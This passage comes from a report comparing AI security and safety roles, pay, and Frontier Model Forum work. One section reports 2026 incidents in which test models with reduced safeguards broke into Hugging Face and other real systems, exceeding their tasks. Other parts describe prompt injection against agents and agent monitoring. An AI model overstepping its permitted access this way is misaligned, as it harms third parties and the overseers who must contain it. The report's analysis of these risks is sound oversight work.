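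- **A customer.** OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* belongs to the Security department, but the team pursues people who misuse models as well as people who attack the company.
- **The model itself.** OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self Improvement Risk)* looks for models that act with growing independence or in ways existing safeguards don't cover.

OpenAI's threat investigator role shows that the boundary between security and safety work isn't strict. A group that uses OpenAI's models to break into other companies may also try to break into OpenAI, and one person can investigate both.

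Pay doesn't follow the boundary between security and safety teams either. The table includes two posts not mentioned above. Anthropic (2026) advertised for an engineer to run experiments in extreme security. Google DeepMind asks for two years of experience in security and privacy in *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026), far less than Anthropic asks for in its security posts.

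| Company and post | Function | Main task | Salary range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber risk researcher | Safety | Build protections against cyber misuse | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber model policy | Safety | Decide what the model should refuse | $207,000–$295,000 |
| OpenAI, insider threat engineer | Security | Detect theft and abuse of access | $266,000–$385,000 |
| Anthropic, security experiments | Security | Test research under extreme isolation | $320,000–$405,000 |
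| Anthropic, risk engineer | Security | Measure and rank security risks | $405,000 |
| Google DeepMind, security and privacy | Security research | Research and engineering | $174,000–$252,000 |

The advertised pay for OpenAI's security post falls between that of its two safety posts. The highest range is for the researcher with machine-learning skills, which suggests that pay at OpenAI depends more on how scarce the skills are than on whether the job is in security or safety. The posts differ in seniority, and most come with shares, so the figures are only a rough guide.

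### What each function needs from the other

If someone steals the weights, most of the safety staff's work no longer protects anyone, and safety testing can make the loss worse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that evaluators often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's guardrails. They need these versions to find out the most dangerous things a model can do. A helpful-only copy is more useful to a thief than the public model because the thief doesn't have to remove any guardrails. The safety team's test copies may therefore need the company's strictest protection.

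Security staff also rely on safety staff to test what a model can do, because the right level of protection depends on its capabilities. If the tests underestimate a model's ability to break into networks, the company may protect it only against criminals when a foreign intelligence service wants to steal it. Secure facilities take so long to build that forecasts matter as much as tests, and OpenAI's Preparedness post lists predicting future capabilities as part of the team's mission.

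The skills have begun to overlap too. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* is a safety post that involves building monitors for AI that may not follow its developer's intentions. The company prefers candidates with experience detecting and responding to cyberattacks.

### How the 2026 incidents made behaviour a security matter

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during internal cybersecurity tests. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. A few days later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's testing. CTech mentions reports of similar behaviour by a Meta model. The OpenAI and Anthropic models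 were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities.

For Hugging Face, the incident was a break-in, and its staff had to repair the damage whatever the agents' reasons. OpenAI needed security engineers to find out what the agents had reached and shut them out, and alignment researchers to explain why the models went so far beyond their task. Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two problems in its models' behaviour. The first was motivated reasoning, which may have led the models to explain away evidence that the systems in front of them were real. The second was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had not finished its investigation when it published these conclusions.

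Security teams have long run untrusted programs in isolation. Better isolation would help with incidents like these, and it doesn't require anyone to understand why a model acts as it does. But a developer can also retrain a model, and can often read the reasoning it writes before it acts. A company that relied on isolation alone would give up both advantages.

Poor communication between teams was part of the problem at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed early signs of the agents' behaviour in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over related activity, but those leading the response did not know the full extent of the agents' behaviour or understand its significance. They dealt with the immediate problem, testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

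Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed, calling keeping close tabs on agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). He has a point, but logs help only if somebody knows what to look for and whom to tell. A security analyst might see unusual network activity and mistake it for a technical fault, while a safety researcher might see a model behaving oddly and not know that it had reached anything important.

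OpenAI has since written clearer rules for when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitoring system now alerts researchers and security engineers together. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the new rule, someone who wants to continue an expensive training run has to show that it is not dangerous, whereas normally someone who wants to stop it has to show that it is. This gives the people on duty more power to stop work than any of the job posts mentions. The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are frequent, because each one may hold up costly research.

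Outsiders still depend largely on the companies to tell them about such events. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, argued that the Hugging Face incident did not seem to qualify for mandatory reporting under California, New York or Illinois law.

### How the companies moved their staff

Anthropic's largest reorganisation began in early April, before the July incidents. Its security team started directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and staff were using many more autonomous agents.

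The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. As part of this effort, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

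The 150 engineers were not a response to the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, and their work did not prevent them. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The company had concentrated on protecting its own systems, but the incidents happened in an outside organisation's test environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking the testers to commit to practices such as isolation and live monitoring.

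OpenAI's main response came in August, after its incident, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. That figure comes from one unnamed person cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI confirms in general terms that it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment.

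OpenAI also paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research workloads involving its Astra model or cyber capabilities had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. Researchers therefore had to satisfy security requirements even where the original worry was the model's behaviour.

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in the same months, though not necessarily because of the incident. In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, citing Wired, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the aim was to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

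The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate risks such as cyber and biology. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

TNW reasonably argues that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can influence a model as it develops. But spreading specialists out may leave no single team aware of all the risks, and safety staff may find it harder to oppose a launch if they report to the leaders who want it. In a past incident, early signs did not reach the right people, so the arrangement will depend heavily on OpenAI's new rules for raising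 an alarm.

### Access, publication and dissent

Safety researchers want many people to examine a model closely, while least privilege calls for as few as possible. Suppose that each person with full access has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year and a 5% chance of discovering a particular dangerous behaviour. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats people as independent:

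| People with full access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that someone discovers the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 5% | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% |
| 40 | 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18% | 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87% |

Both groups are being reasonable, because with 40 people the company learns much more about its model and is also much more likely to lose it. The best solution is to let all 40 study the model without giving them the weights. Anthropic's post for security experiments includes a project in which even internal researchers would work only through an interface. The engineer would join the research teams, record exactly where this disrupts their work, and measure the lost productivity, so that the two teams could argue from measurements instead of guesses.

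Outside testers pose the same problem, since each is effectively another insider, but their work can be worth the risk. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two government bodies' testing materially improved the security of its systems. It has since agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Employees are supposed to share information with METR, except on certain subjects that Anthropic thinks are likely to leak, such as model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

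An architecture is a valuable secret, so the exclusion makes sense for security. It may also hide something an evaluator needs to know. Today's models often write out their reasoning in readable words, but a new architecture could do more of it in a form nobody can follow. An evaluator could still test such a model's behaviour, but would learn about the change much later than someone who had seen the plans.

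Publication causes a similar disagreement. Safety researchers publish so that others can check and adopt their methods, but describing a defence also helps attackers. The holder of Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist Engineer, Model Threat Defense* post builds systems to stop people copying a model's capabilities, and is also expected to publish. One compromise is to publish the general method and keep the exact settings secret. Anthropic similarly redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap but lets all full-time employees read the full text.

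The hardest conflict is between raising safety concerns and watching for insider threats. An insider-risk investigator looks for signs such as private contact with outsiders and unusual interest in sensitive projects. An employee who wants an independent opinion on a safety problem may show the same signs.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" after the three had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. According to the investigation in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that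 person. The company dismissed them a week later.

OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them for privacy. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without knowing what the messages contained. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to discuss concerns with independent experts.

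OpenAI also had reason to worry about insiders. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had wanted to hire him for a planned AI business. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

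In the same Reuters report, five people said OpenAI staff had warned the company's leaders about lax security controls since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian account of the Reuters report, adds that the company keeps its weights and most sensitive projects outside the shared code repository.

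In that dispute, the competing interest was speed, and pressure to move quickly can hurt both security and safety work. Compartmentalising the code and waiting for safety tests both slow researchers down. Employees are often the first to notice a lax security control. If they come to see the insider-risk team mainly as a threat to people who complain, they will report fewer weaknesses to the security department.

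## The security posts the Frontier Model Forum advertised

The Frontier Model Forum also separates safety from security in its job titles. Its security staff bring together experts from the member companies and write up what they agree on. The staff don't defend systems or hold model weights, which the companies do themselves.

The Forum was advertising for an AI Security Manager in December 2024 and a Head of AI Security in April 2025. Both posts cover the same two workstreams, the Forum's term for its long-running programmes. The AI security workstream develops practices for building and deploying frontier AI securely, which includes keeping intruders away from the weights. The AI-cyber workstream studies how attackers might use frontier AI in their own operations. Weight theft connects the two, because a thief who copies a model that is good at hacking can use it to attack others.

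### Running meetings and writing guidance

The *Head of AI Security* advertised by the Frontier Model Forum would plan both workstreams with the Forum's leadership, run working groups and workshops, and take papers from first draft to publication. They would also speak for the Forum to outsiders and judge whether each programme has met its aims.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Manager* posting, the manager does more of the groundwork, including memos for experts to read before a meeting, literature reviews, surveys and some basic administration. The manager also helps organise workshops and interview experts, noting where their practices agree and differ.

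The Forum could, for example, take up how few people should have access to a company's weights, a question that divided RAND's experts in 2024. The manager could survey the member companies on how many people have access and why, then summarise the answers in a memo. The head would chair a workshop on the memo, find out which differences remained, and draft a recommendation. The companies would comment on the draft, and the Forum would publish a version they could accept. Each company would then decide whether to follow it.

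The Forum wants the head to drive forward "consensus viewpoints" on threat models, evaluations, mitigations, and thresholds (the points at which a capability or risk calls for more protection). Consensus is hard to reach on anything demanding. Suppose that each of the six members has an 80% chance of accepting a strict limit on access, and that they decide independently. The chance that all six accept it is only about one in four:

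0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The 80% figure is invented, and the Forum may not require every member to agree. But the calculation shows why a head might settle for looser wording, such as a recommendation to restrict access to "authorised personnel" without saying how many. However, companies are more likely to follow guidance that their own experts helped to write. A good head would know how far to push the members before one refused.

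Neither post gives its holder any power over a member's systems. If a workshop revealed that one company kept unencrypted checkpoints, the head could raise the matter and write about the general problem, but couldn't order the company to encrypt them.

The holders of these posts might still learn things useful to an attacker. In March 2025 the member companies agreed to share information about threats to their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists attack vectors and likely attackers as examples of what they might share. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page says that experts review all the workstream's material before publication because it could help attackers. Neither security posting mentions background checks, though the Forum may carry them out.

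The Forum doesn't say to whom the Head of AI Security formally reports. The head works with the Forum's leadership, and with its Executive Director on finding opportunities for new guidance. The manager works with the head and senior leadership. Judging by their titles, none of the six board members in the annual report runs security at their company, and most work on policy or public affairs. The Forum therefore depends on its working groups to hear from the people who know how the companies protect their models.

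### Whom the Forum wanted

The Forum's main criteria for the head are experience managing programmes, strong writing and editing, and skill in running workshops. Cybersecurity appears in these criteria only as the subject of the writing projects and workshops, and it doesn't appear in the manager's main criteria.

The Forum separately lists technical knowledge among the things that would make someone a strong candidate. For the head, these are an advanced degree or extensive professional experience in AI or cybersecurity, familiarity with cybersecurity standards and information-sharing, and experience with cyber evaluations. These evaluations include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model or person breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

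These evaluations measure how well a model can attack other people's computers, so they belong mainly to AI-cyber. Neither list mentions experience with insider threats, encryption keys or confidential computing. An engineer who had spent ten years protecting keys at a bank would have relevant knowledge, but would also need to show they could get rival companies to agree on a text. Someone who had edited cybersecurity standards might be a better match, even if they had never run a company's defences.

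That is a sensible choice for a convening job, since the members' experts supply the technical detail. But companies have an interest in calling an expensive control unworkable, and a chair without much technical experience may find it hard to tell whether they are right. The chair could ask outside experts, whom the Forum also invites to its workshops, but would first have to realize that the claim was doubtful.

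### The safety posts were almost the same job

In January 2025 the Forum was also advertising for an *AI Safety Manager*. Much of that posting repeats the security posting word for word, with the subject changed.

| | AI Security Manager | AI Safety Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI security, AI-cyber | Safety evaluations, safety frameworks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
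| Works with | Head of AI Security | Head of AI Safety |
| Main tasks | Memos, literature reviews, surveys, workshops | The same |
| Preferred training | Master's degree or advanced training in AI or cybersecurity | Master's degree or advanced training in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or computational social science |
| Preferred experience of testing models | Benchmarks, red-teaming, cyber ranges, capture-the-flag | Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies |

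An uplift study compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. This method suits biology because a person usually does the physical work, using the model for advice. In a cyber range, by contrast, the model can often carry out the attack itself.

The Forum treats extensive professional experience as an alternative to an advanced degree for its Head of AI Security. In its *Head of AI Safety* posting, from April 2025, it prefers a PhD or other advanced degree and doesn't offer that alternative. Many good security specialists learned their trade at work, so a strict preference for degrees would have put some of them off.

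### What the label tells an applicant

The Forum put cyber misuse under security and biological misuse under safety, although both raise the questions of how much help from a model is too much, how to test for it, and what protection to add. OpenAI's safety department handles these questions for cyber misuse. A researcher who tests whether models can break into networks could therefore apply for a safety job at OpenAI and a security job at the Forum.

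The Forum's arrangement makes sense because AI-cyber and AI security both need people who understand how attackers work. The Forum's AI-cyber programme draws on specialists in network security, cryptography and incident response, who could also advise on protecting weights. The Forum's annual report also covers the two workstreams in a single section, while its biology and frameworks workstreams each have their own.

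The drawback is that different staff make similar decisions about misuse. If the safety staff chose one method for setting a threshold for biological help and the security staff chose another for hacking, a company would have to fit both into the same frontier AI framework. The two heads could avoid this by working together, but neither posting lists that as a specific duty.

The Forum used the labels "safety" and "security" loosely. It described the safety manager's work as being at the forefront of "AI safety and/or security", and it asked the security staff to seek agreement on "safety evaluations". An applicant can reasonably use the word "security" in these titles to judge which experts the holder will meet and which research the holder will read. But the daily work is the same as in the safety posts, and the title doesn't necessarily mean that the holder will protect a computer system.

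The best way to tell whether a post is research coordination or operational security is to look at the work it requires. A post that produces only workshops and papers is research coordination, whatever its title, while one that involves writing code, watching for intruders or managing access is operational security. Someone who wants to protect model weights from spies would do that more directly at a company that has model weights.

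### Did the Forum fill the posts?

The public record doesn't show whether the Forum filled either security post. The dates above show when it was advertising the posts, but not when it started or stopped. The manager was supposed to work with the Head of AI Security, yet the Forum was still advertising for a head four months later. It may not have filled the post by then, or it may have left an old posting online.

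The Frontier Model Forum was still setting itself up at the time. The duties in its *Operations Manager* posting, also from December 2024, include developing procedures for recruiting staff and reviewing their work. In September 2025 the Forum said on its careers page that it expected to grow soon and was considering various roles, but it listed none. It had said the same in July 2024.

Late in 2025 the Forum advertised for a Director of Programs, with applications open until 10 December. The director's duties included overseeing all the workstreams and designing the security ones. At about the same time, the Forum advertised for an *AI Biosecurity Manager* to work with this director on biological and chemical risks. That posting gives a deadline of 15 January 2025, presumably a mistake for 2026, since it mentions the information-sharing agreement that members signed in March 2025.

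These posts suggest that the Forum changed its structure during 2025. The Head of AI Safety had been responsible for biological and chemical risks, and the Head of AI Security for directing the security workstreams. By December, a single director was to oversee both areas. The Forum may have replaced its two heads with one director and hired a specialist manager for each subject, although the postings would also fit a director placed above the two existing heads. The Forum doesn't explain the change in any of these postings.

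The known facts about 2026 fit either reading. In June the Forum's Executive Director appeared at a US House subcommittee hearing on AI security, for which he submitted *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). The Head of AI Security was supposed to represent the Forum to outsiders, but a congressional committee may prefer to hear from the head of an organisation, so the Executive Director's appearance is weak evidence that the post was empty. *Dr. Laura Courchesne*, a profile by the think tank CNAS of one of its 2026 fellows, describes her as the Forum's managing director. She works on biological, nuclear, cyber and security risks and oversees information-sharing, including intelligence about threats. At least one senior person therefore covers subjects that the Forum had divided between safety and security in early 2025.

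The Frontier Model Forum has continued its security work. Its *Publications* page lists papers from the first half of 2026 on cyber risks and on securing AI agents. In November the Forum released a method for rating techniques that get around a model's cyber safeguards. In the announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, an Anthropic executive thanks the Forum's team and security experts from the member companies. The announcement doesn't name a head of security at the Forum.

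In March 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed no open roles on its *Careers* page but invited people to send a cover letter and CV anyway. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) had by then removed the careers link from its site menu, so the page was easy to miss. *Frontier Model Forum*, a page on the job board of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, showed no openings in June either. The Forum may have recruited since then, perhaps without advertising publicly.

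### Comparable posts outside the companies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs more conventional security staff because it runs its own systems and tests models before their release. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* posting, which closed on 19 July 2026, is for an engineer who writes code that other teams build on. The work includes managing encryption keys, dividing networks into separate parts, and checking that software hasn't been altered. The engineer also helps to detect intruders and plan responses suited to model testing. A mistake might let an attacker reach confidential material that a developer has shared with the government.

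AISI wants its security engineers to make researchers' work easier. It would rather they build secure tools that colleagues are glad to use than write policies telling colleagues to be careful. Researchers have less reason to bypass the secure route if it is also the quickest.

The closest match to the Head of AI Security may be the *Senior Research Manager* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The post, advertised in July 2025, is to lead a "Frontier Security" team of six. The manager chooses and reviews research, supervises the researchers, helps raise money, and presents the work to officials in Washington. "Security" in the team's name mostly means national security. The team studies, for example, how autonomous systems affect the balance between cyber attack and defence, and how the US government could buy reliable AI.

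A research manager at IAPS can recommend something every AI company dislikes, whereas the Forum's head has to look for what its members will accept. But the Forum's head can bring the companies' engineers together, and they may tell each other things they wouldn't tell a think tank.

The Frontier Model Forum advertised its security posts, whereas another industry body, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), elected the first leaders of its technical steering committee. CoSAI brings together experts from many companies to develop and share ways to secure AI systems. According to its *J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic Elected* (2024), the committee oversees the coalition's releases and manages its workstreams with their chairs and contributors. Its first leaders already worked for IBM and Anthropic, so they have current experience of real systems, but the coalition's guidance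 will affect their employers. A full-time employee of the Forum has more time and does not work for any one member company, though the members collectively fund the Forum.

CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation that hires coordinators. *Jobs at OASIS*, a page from June 2024, describes a programme manager who leads companies, government agencies and research institutes through projects in fields such as encryption and access management, and helps them finish their work and get others to adopt it. The job covers a wider range of subjects but is otherwise much like the work the Frontier Model Forum wanted from its security staff.

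In April 2026, the World Economic Forum, an unrelated organisation, also advertised for someone to lead work on frontier AI. The job is another coordinating role with a published salary, though it isn't about security.

### Pay

The Frontier Model Forum gave no salary for either security post. The employers' own figures for other posts outside the companies are:

| Post | Main work | Advertised salary |
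|---|---|---|
| AISI, security engineer | Build and protect systems for testing models | £65,000–£145,000 |
| IAPS, research manager | Lead research on AI and national security | $111,000–$220,000 |
| World Economic Forum, frontier AI lead | Lead initiatives on frontier AI systems | $130,000–$155,000 |

The salary in the last row comes from the World Economic Forum's *Lead, Frontier AI Systems, Centre for AI Excellence* (2026) posting and applies to San Francisco. All three ranges are well below what the largest developers offer for security work, such as Anthropic's $405,000 for a risk engineer. The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, so matching Anthropic's figure for one person would have taken more than an eighth of it:

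$405,000 ÷ $3,000,000 = 13.5%

The Forum didn't need to match that, because it was hiring for coordination and writing, which usually pay less than engineering. The IAPS and World Economic Forum ranges are a better guide to what such work pays. But the Forum may have offered something different, since a body funded by some of the world's richest companies might pay more than a think tank.

AISI's pay shows how far a government has to depart from its normal salaries to recruit technical staff. At the highest grade, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the basic salary of £74,605. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the basic salary to a pension, about £21,600 a year at that grade. The institute says the job is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff because it needs deep technical expertise in frontier AI.

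### Are there enough qualified people?

Few people have long experience in both frontier AI and security, since frontier AI is so new. Judging by their requirements, many employers don't seem to expect both. AISI says applicants needn't be career security specialists and expects them to learn more about security on the job, with mentoring and a training budget. IAPS doesn't expect its manager to be an expert in everything the team covers, and the Frontier Model Forum would consider applicants with a background in either AI or cybersecurity.

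This is consistent with a shortage, but it doesn't prove one. Employers often loosen their requirements to attract more applicants, but AISI may instead think that a good software engineer can learn security faster than a security specialist can learn to build its systems. Some organisations still ask for a lot. The World Economic Forum wants its frontier AI lead to have a master's degree and at least seven years' experience, though work on technology governance can count towards that experience.

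High salaries are ambiguous too. Anthropic may pay its risk engineer so much because hardly anyone can do the job, or because it competes with other rich companies for every kind of engineer. The number of qualified applicants and the time each post stayed vacant would be better evidence, but none of these employers gives either figure in its postings.

Anthropic's decision in 2026 to move about 150 product engineers to security and related work is more informative. Recruiting that many specialists would have taken much longer, even in a well-supplied market. The move shows that capable engineers can help with at least part of the work without having worked in security before, as AISI also assumes, but not that they can replace the smaller number of specialists who know how a foreign intelligence service operates.

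Vetting further reduces the supply of candidates for the most sensitive jobs. AISI's engineer needs a UK government security clearance and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The SL5 draft also calls for intensive screening, so a company that wanted to reach SL5 quickly could find some of its best engineers ineligible to work on it.

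## What the Frontier Model Forum's security work has produced

Whoever held the Forum's security posts would have worked with a small budget. In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum gives operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Programmes took 55–61% of its spending. If it spent everything it received in 2025, its programmes cost at most:

$3,000,000 × 0.61 ≈ $1.8 million

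That money had to pay for biology, frontier AI frameworks and information-sharing as well as the two security workstreams. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund backed by its founding members and several philanthropic donors. In November 2025 the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, which exceeded the Forum's own operating revenue for the year.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. New members must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of working on safety, and intend to contribute. Each company has one seat on the board, and no director comes from outside the six companies. The directors include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

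*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) notes that the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and similar bodies. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it.

### The 2024 baseline

The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, published in July 2024, is its main public guidance on protecting models. It contains 29 recommendations in six groups.

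| Group | Number | Examples | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security principles | 7 | Least privilege, approval by two or more administrators | No |
| Finding weaknesses | 6 | Penetration tests, software updates, rewards for reporting flaws | No |
| Deploying and distributing models | 5 | Encrypted weights, backups, rules for outside testers | Partly |
| Insider threats | 5 | Activity logs, labels on sensitive data, staff training | No |
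| Incident response | 2 | Plans for escalation and recovery | No |
| Existing standards | 4 | ISO 27001, NIST's guidance on secure software | Mostly not |

Only one of the 29 mentions weights. It calls for encrypting them in storage and in transit, as a bank would with customer records. Two others in the same group are more particular to AI. A developer that lets another company distribute its model should use the licence to extend its security controls to that company's systems, and developers should set clear rules for outsiders who test their models. The Mistral leak, which came from a customer's employee, shows why such terms matter.

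Ordinary security advice is still worth following. The Russian group that read Microsoft executives' email got in by guessing a password, and the Forum recommends login methods that resist this kind of attack. Several of the Forum's recommendations, such as the insider-threat programme, also appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3.

The Forum's brief recommends backups but doesn't mention that each backup is another copy to steal. It doesn't advise companies to keep few copies or store them centrally. It also leaves out hardened interfaces, egress limits and confidential computing, although RAND's report of the same year covered all of these.

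A larger weakness is that the Forum doesn't say which attackers the measures should stop. It recommends penetration testing, for example, but that could mean one tester for two days or an elite team for several months. RAND's levels distinguish between these. The Forum has no levels, so its advice is the same for a model that writes emails and one that could automate AI research. It suggests independent audits against general standards, but the brief itself contains no tests that an auditor could use to pass or fail a company.

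The Forum called the recommendations a starting point that might not suit every firm, which was reasonable for a first brief. It promised later briefs with more detail on practices unique to frontier models.

### What came after it

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had listed 20 more briefs, technical reports and research updates. Five have biology in their titles, and none has weights or model theft. These five come closest to security:

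| Date | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AI for cyber defence | Helping defenders use AI |
| February 2026 | Cyber risks in frontier AI frameworks | Misuse of models |
| February 2026 | Adversarial distillation | Copying through the public interface |
| May 2026 | Information-sharing and incident reporting | Procedures |
| June 2026 | Security of AI agents | Attacks on agents in use |

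The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the points at which members say a model's hacking ability calls for more protection. The Forum found that members broadly agree on two warning signs. One is a model that greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can complete an attack without human help.

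The details differ, however. Amazon's threshold covers a model that helps someone with undergraduate-level knowledge find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's thresholds requires a model to break into a fully patched corporate network by itself, so a model could cross Amazon's threshold well before it crossed this one. The Forum also acknowledges that companies have not settled how much help counts as "significant".

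The report covers misuse and explicitly excludes safeguards that protect the models themselves. It also notes that members' thresholds rarely account for how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use AI, even though such attackers could do the most harm. These attackers are also the most able to steal weights.

One of the main risks discussed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. For example, an attacker might send an email telling the agent to forward its owner's private messages. The Forum relays a proposal that high-risk agents should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

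A developer could apply this rule to its own coding agents, although the brief isn't about weights. An agent that can read the weight files and browse the web would then have no means of sending anything out, even in a web request. An assessor could check this by looking at the agent's permissions, whereas most of the 2024 advice doesn't allow such a check. The Forum warns that such limits make agents less useful.

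### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in models or their safeguards, including jailbreaks and corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into or manipulate models without permission. Members can share likely attackers, attack vectors and technical signs of an intrusion.
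- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

Weight theft belongs mainly under threats. A simple example shows how sharing could help. Suppose an intruder tries the same trick on all six companies, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

If one company notices a trick and quickly warns the others, they can all look for it. With ten companies, the chance that at least one notices rises to 97%. These figures are invented and assume that the companies notice independently, but they show why the Forum would want more participants. The Forum said in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

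The members are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they can tell each other. A warning about an unreleased model's abilities could also reveal a company's product plans. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But in June 2026, more than a year after the members signed, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public.

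According to the February update, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on how models should answer questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The update gave no example of a warning about an attempt to steal weights, though the Forum might well keep such a warning confidential.

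Nobody outside the agreement can verify how much the members use it. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't say how many warnings members have exchanged, how quickly they sent them, or whether any warning has stopped an attack. Because sharing is voluntary, a company could sign and contribute very little. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without revealing any flaw or attacker.

The agreement also doesn't replace reporting to the authorities. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum says it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The concern is reasonable, because companies may keep quiet if warning their peers creates a legal obligation. But six rivals could then know about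 a theft that no regulator knows about. California's law, for instance, wouldn't require a report of a theft that injured nobody.

### Rating a jailbreak

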